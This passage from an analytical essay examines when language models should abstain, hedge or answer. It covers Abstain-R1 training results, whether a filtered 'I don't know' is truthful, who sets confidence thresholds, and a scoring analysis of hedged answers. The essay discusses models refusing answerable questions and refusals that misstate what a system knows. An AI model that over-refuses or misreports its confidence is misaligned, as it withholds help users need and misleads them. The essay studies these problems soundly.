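| Qwen2.5-32B, five examples in the prompt | 70.8 | 15.0 | 66.2 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 58.4 | 50.1 |

Training raised the rate of correct explanations from 0.6% to 55.1%, but most of that gain was possible without it. Adding five solved examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's rate to 44.4%. With the same kind of prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model explained more refusals correctly than Abstain-R1 and was also more accurate on answerable questions.

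The model trained only with reinforcement learning refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions, but only 13% of those refusals included the right explanation, compared with 81% for the full version. A model can therefore learn when to refuse without learning to say why, and the two versions would score almost equally on a test that counts only refusals. The worked examples made most of the difference, since removing the reward for explaining lowered the share of correct explanations only to 78%.

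*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes the duty to admit one's limits on a valid but difficult question from the duty to point out when a question is invalid. Abstain-R1 rewards the second kind of honesty but penalizes the first, scoring "I don't know" on an answerable question lower than a wrong answer. To maximize its reward, even a model with no idea of the answer should refuse only if it thinks the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable.

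Despite this penalty, Abstain-R1 abstained on about a fifth of the answerable questions. A version trained without unanswerable questions almost never did. Including unanswerable questions in training thus led to 19.9 more abstentions per 100 answerable questions, with 9.6 fewer wrong answers and 10.3 fewer correct ones.

Grading the explanations has weaknesses too. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference explanations, so an explanation counts as correct if it matches DeepSeek-V3's account of what is missing. In a check of 100 explanations, o4-mini agreed with human raters on 86. Even a correct explanation doesn't prove that the model refused for that reason. It may have responded to something odd in the question and identified the flaw only while writing the explanation.

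The method would be harder to apply to low confidence. A grader can read a question and see that y is undefined, but can't tell whether the statement "I'm not confident about this date" is true just by reading it. Checking that would require measuring how often the model gets the date right.

### Whose statement is a filtered "I don't know"?

Suppose a model drafts 1710, the correct year of Rømer's death. The estimator gives this answer a 0.6 probability of being correct, which is below the cut-off of 0.75, so the user sees "I don't know". One can object that this reply is false, because the model produced the right answer and, by the system's own estimate, that answer was more likely right than wrong. If an editor replaced an expert's correct answer with "I don't know" and left the expert's name on it, most people would say the editor had misreported the expert.

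A defender of the filter can reply that the user is talking to a whole system made up of the model, its instructions and the filter. On this view, "I" refers to that system, and its confidence in 1710 was too low to release it. A newspaper does something similar when it leaves out a reporter's unconfirmed claim, even if the claim later proves true. The system could also avoid the problem by saying "I'm not confident enough to answer."

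This reply is convincing about who is speaking, but it makes the wording more important. "I don't know" suggests that there is no answer to withhold, while "not confident enough" correctly implies that there may be one. OpenAI similarly says its models should use "I don't know" when they have no leading guess, and "I think" when they have one with a "decent likelihood of being wrong". A draft with a 60% chance of being correct calls for "I think".

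The wording also affects later turns. The filter inserts an "I don't know" that the model never wrote, so if the user then asks for a best guess and gets 1710, the first reply looks evasive. "Not confident enough to answer" would be consistent with the guess, but it requires a reliable confidence estimator. If the scores are badly calibrated, the system may report low confidence in answers that are almost always right.

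A trained model writes the refusal itself, which avoids the problem of authorship. But it may have learned "I don't know" only as an output that scores higher than an error. In the mathematics experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, each prompt included a scoring rule under which "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer lost points. A model that follows this rule says "I don't know" when answering isn't worth the risk, and an external threshold triggers a refusal under the same condition.

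Learning to say "I don't know" through rewards doesn't make the phrase insincere. Children also learn to admit ignorance partly because adults approve of it. The phrase's sincerity depends on whether the model says it because it has a low chance of being right. Experiments on models' internals suggest that this is only one of several causes. So for now, a trained refusal isn't clearly a more truthful report than one triggered by an external confidence threshold. "Not confident enough to answer" would often be better wording for both.

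### Who should set the threshold, and should users know it?

Chow's rule sets a confidence threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of a refusal, but it doesn't determine whose harm should count. The user usually suffers most from a wrong answer and knows best what the answer is for. But an operator may have good reasons to be stricter than some users would like. A hospital, for example, could require 95% confidence for questions about doses even if a hurried doctor would accept 80%. A sensible arrangement would let the operator set a minimum threshold for high-stakes subjects and let users choose their own threshold above it.

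This arrangement is easier with an external threshold, which an operator can move at any time. With trained abstention, operators and users can adjust the developer's level of caution only through instructions. OpenAI's policy permits such adjustments. Its section on expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", the lowest of OpenAI's five levels of authority.

Disclosing the threshold would make refusals easier to interpret. In a well-calibrated system with a threshold of 0.5, "I don't know" means that the best answer was probably wrong. With a threshold of 0.95, the system may say "I don't know" even when its best answer has a 90% chance of being right. A user who knew this might ask for the answer and check it. Disclosure also fits Anthropic's stated aim that people's trust in AI should be "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted".

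Publishing only the threshold could give a false impression of precision, because scores calibrated on one set of questions can be far off on another, as happened with Terven and colleagues' selector. An operator should also publish the measured risk and coverage for each type of question. For a model with trained abstention, these measurements are the only meaningful disclosure, since its behavior may be far from the threshold its rewards imply.

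### When a hedged answer is better than silence

Abstaining discards any partial information the model has. In the earlier example of semantic entropy, the model's answers vary on the exact year of Rømer's death, but nine of the ten fall between 1708 and 1712. "Around 1710" would be correct and useful. OpenAI recommends approximate answers like this for uncertain quantities, using round numbers, ranges and words such as "about".

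OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. But a model has to decide whether to answer, and how confidently, before it knows whether its answer is right. The ranking also doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, so it is compatible with a cautious model or a bold one.

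Suppose a correct answer still scores 1, abstaining 0 and an error −3, while a hedged answer scores 0.8 if correct and −1 if wrong, because the warning leads many users to check it. If p is the probability of being correct, hedging beats abstaining when 0.8p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 0.56. A plain answer beats a hedged one only when p is above about 0.91. The draft with a 60% chance of being correct would lose 0.6 points on average as a plain answer and gain 0.08 as a hedged one. Chow's original rule, which allows only answering or abstaining, would have withheld it.

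In general, let a hedged answer earn h if correct and lose w if wrong, while a plain error loses L. Hedging is the best choice at some levels of confidence exactly when w < hL, meaning that the hedge reduces the harm of an error by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of a correct answer. If users ignore the hedge, w equals L and hedging never helps. A hedged guess at the MD5 hash of "gremlin" isn't worth giving either, because p, the probability that it is correct, is practically zero. OpenAI counts "I believe" followed by an incorrect hash as a violation.

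Hedging can also become a way to avoid committing to an answer. A model that adds "I might be wrong" to everything gives users as little information as one that refuses everything. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" in a passage quoted in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, and wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". To be useful, hedges must track the chance of error as closely as refusals should. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged too rarely and too indiscriminately to do this.

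Both methods could produce better hedges. A system with an external threshold could use two cut-offs. It would release answers above the higher one unchanged, add "I think" to answers between the two, and abstain below the lower one. If a model is trained to report its confidence as a number, a system could translate that number into the same phrases. This would suit OpenAI's preference for everyday language over percentages unless the user or developer asks for them.
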